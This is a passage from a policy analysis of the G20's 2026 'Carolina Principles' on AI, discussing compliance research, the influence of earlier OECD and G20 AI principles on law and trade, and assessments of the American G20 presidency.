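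- Wu and Kaur give three different end dates for the period they cover: 31 May, 20 August and 5 November 2025. A reader cannot be sure how long each government had.

These reports also cover only leaders' commitments, so the ministers' endorsement in Chapel Hill will not get its own score. If the leaders adopt the principles at Doral, the researchers might include one of the aims in a later report, but only if they decide that "aim to" counts as a commitment.

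### Did the 2019 AI principles change anything?

No study seems to have measured whether the G20 AI Principles of 2019 changed national policy. The closest evidence is Kirton's finding that digital promises about AI tend to have higher compliance. That pattern is weak because it rests on only 19 digital promises, and it does not show that the 2019 principles had any effect.

The OECD's work from the same year has had some influence. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system in words close to the OECD's revised definition. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, which South Korea has since joined, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to take account of international AI principles such as explainability, transparency and fairness. Voluntary principles can therefore influence law and trade agreements, though it may take years. In both cases the OECD probably mattered more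 than the G20, which had copied the OECD's principles.

The Carolina Principles could have a similar effect. Stan argues that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its language when they act at home and that this language shapes what regulators believe they are allowed to do. A minister who opposed a new AI law could say that the country had agreed to rely on existing rules. In trade talks, an American negotiator could remind the EU or India that it had endorsed "performance-based" standards and ask why a particular rule prescribes a design instead.

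A supporter of the new law could also quote the principles, arguing that existing rules do not "adequately" cover the problem, and the EU or India could point to the statement that members should apply the principles flexibly. As of early December, there seems to be no public example of a government using them in a trade negotiation. Trump and Bolt have already used them in the American debate about regulation, and both described them as stricter than they are. Vague wording can still have political effects, because people who never see the four-page text may remember only Trump's and Bolt's descriptions.

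### Assessments of the American presidency

How long the principles matter also depends on what later hosts do with them. South Africa's presidency reviewed the G20's first full cycle of presidencies, from 2008 to 2024, and reported that members agreed the group had become less effective (South African Presidency, 2025). Most members blamed geopolitical tension, an ever broader agenda and too little continuity from one year to the next.

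The United States narrowed the G20's agenda. Before its G20 presidency began, Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) suggested that a narrower programme could allow more focused progress. The agreement in Chapel Hill supports that prediction, but the finance and trade ministers' meetings do not. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*, published in November 2026, calls a leaner G20 "not inherently a bad idea" but lists China's objections and the quarrel with South Africa among the barriers to results.

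Continuity between G20 presidencies weakened under the United States. Peter Fabricius of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, wrote in an analysis carried by allAfrica (2026) that the Americans had dropped almost all of South Africa's development agenda. He found that the African Union and other members interested in development had offered little resistance. Brozus (2026), in *Finale in Miami*, a paper for the German foreign policy institute SWP, calls the American G20 presidency "disruptive".

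Other members may have been waiting for the presidency to end. Before it began, one delegate told the Taipei Times (2025) that countries could at worst "lay low" for a year and then resume their work. If many governments took that view, endorsing a flexible, non-binding text was an easy way to avoid a fight with the host.

The G20's approach to AI has often changed with the presidency. Policy Innovation Lab's *Synthesising G20 messages on AI, DPI and digital transformation* traces how Indonesia treated AI mainly as a matter of data and skills in 2022, and how India took a pro-innovation approach a year later. Britain will hold the next presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's article in Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) is titled "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda", pairing AI with climate, which the Carolina Principles leave out.
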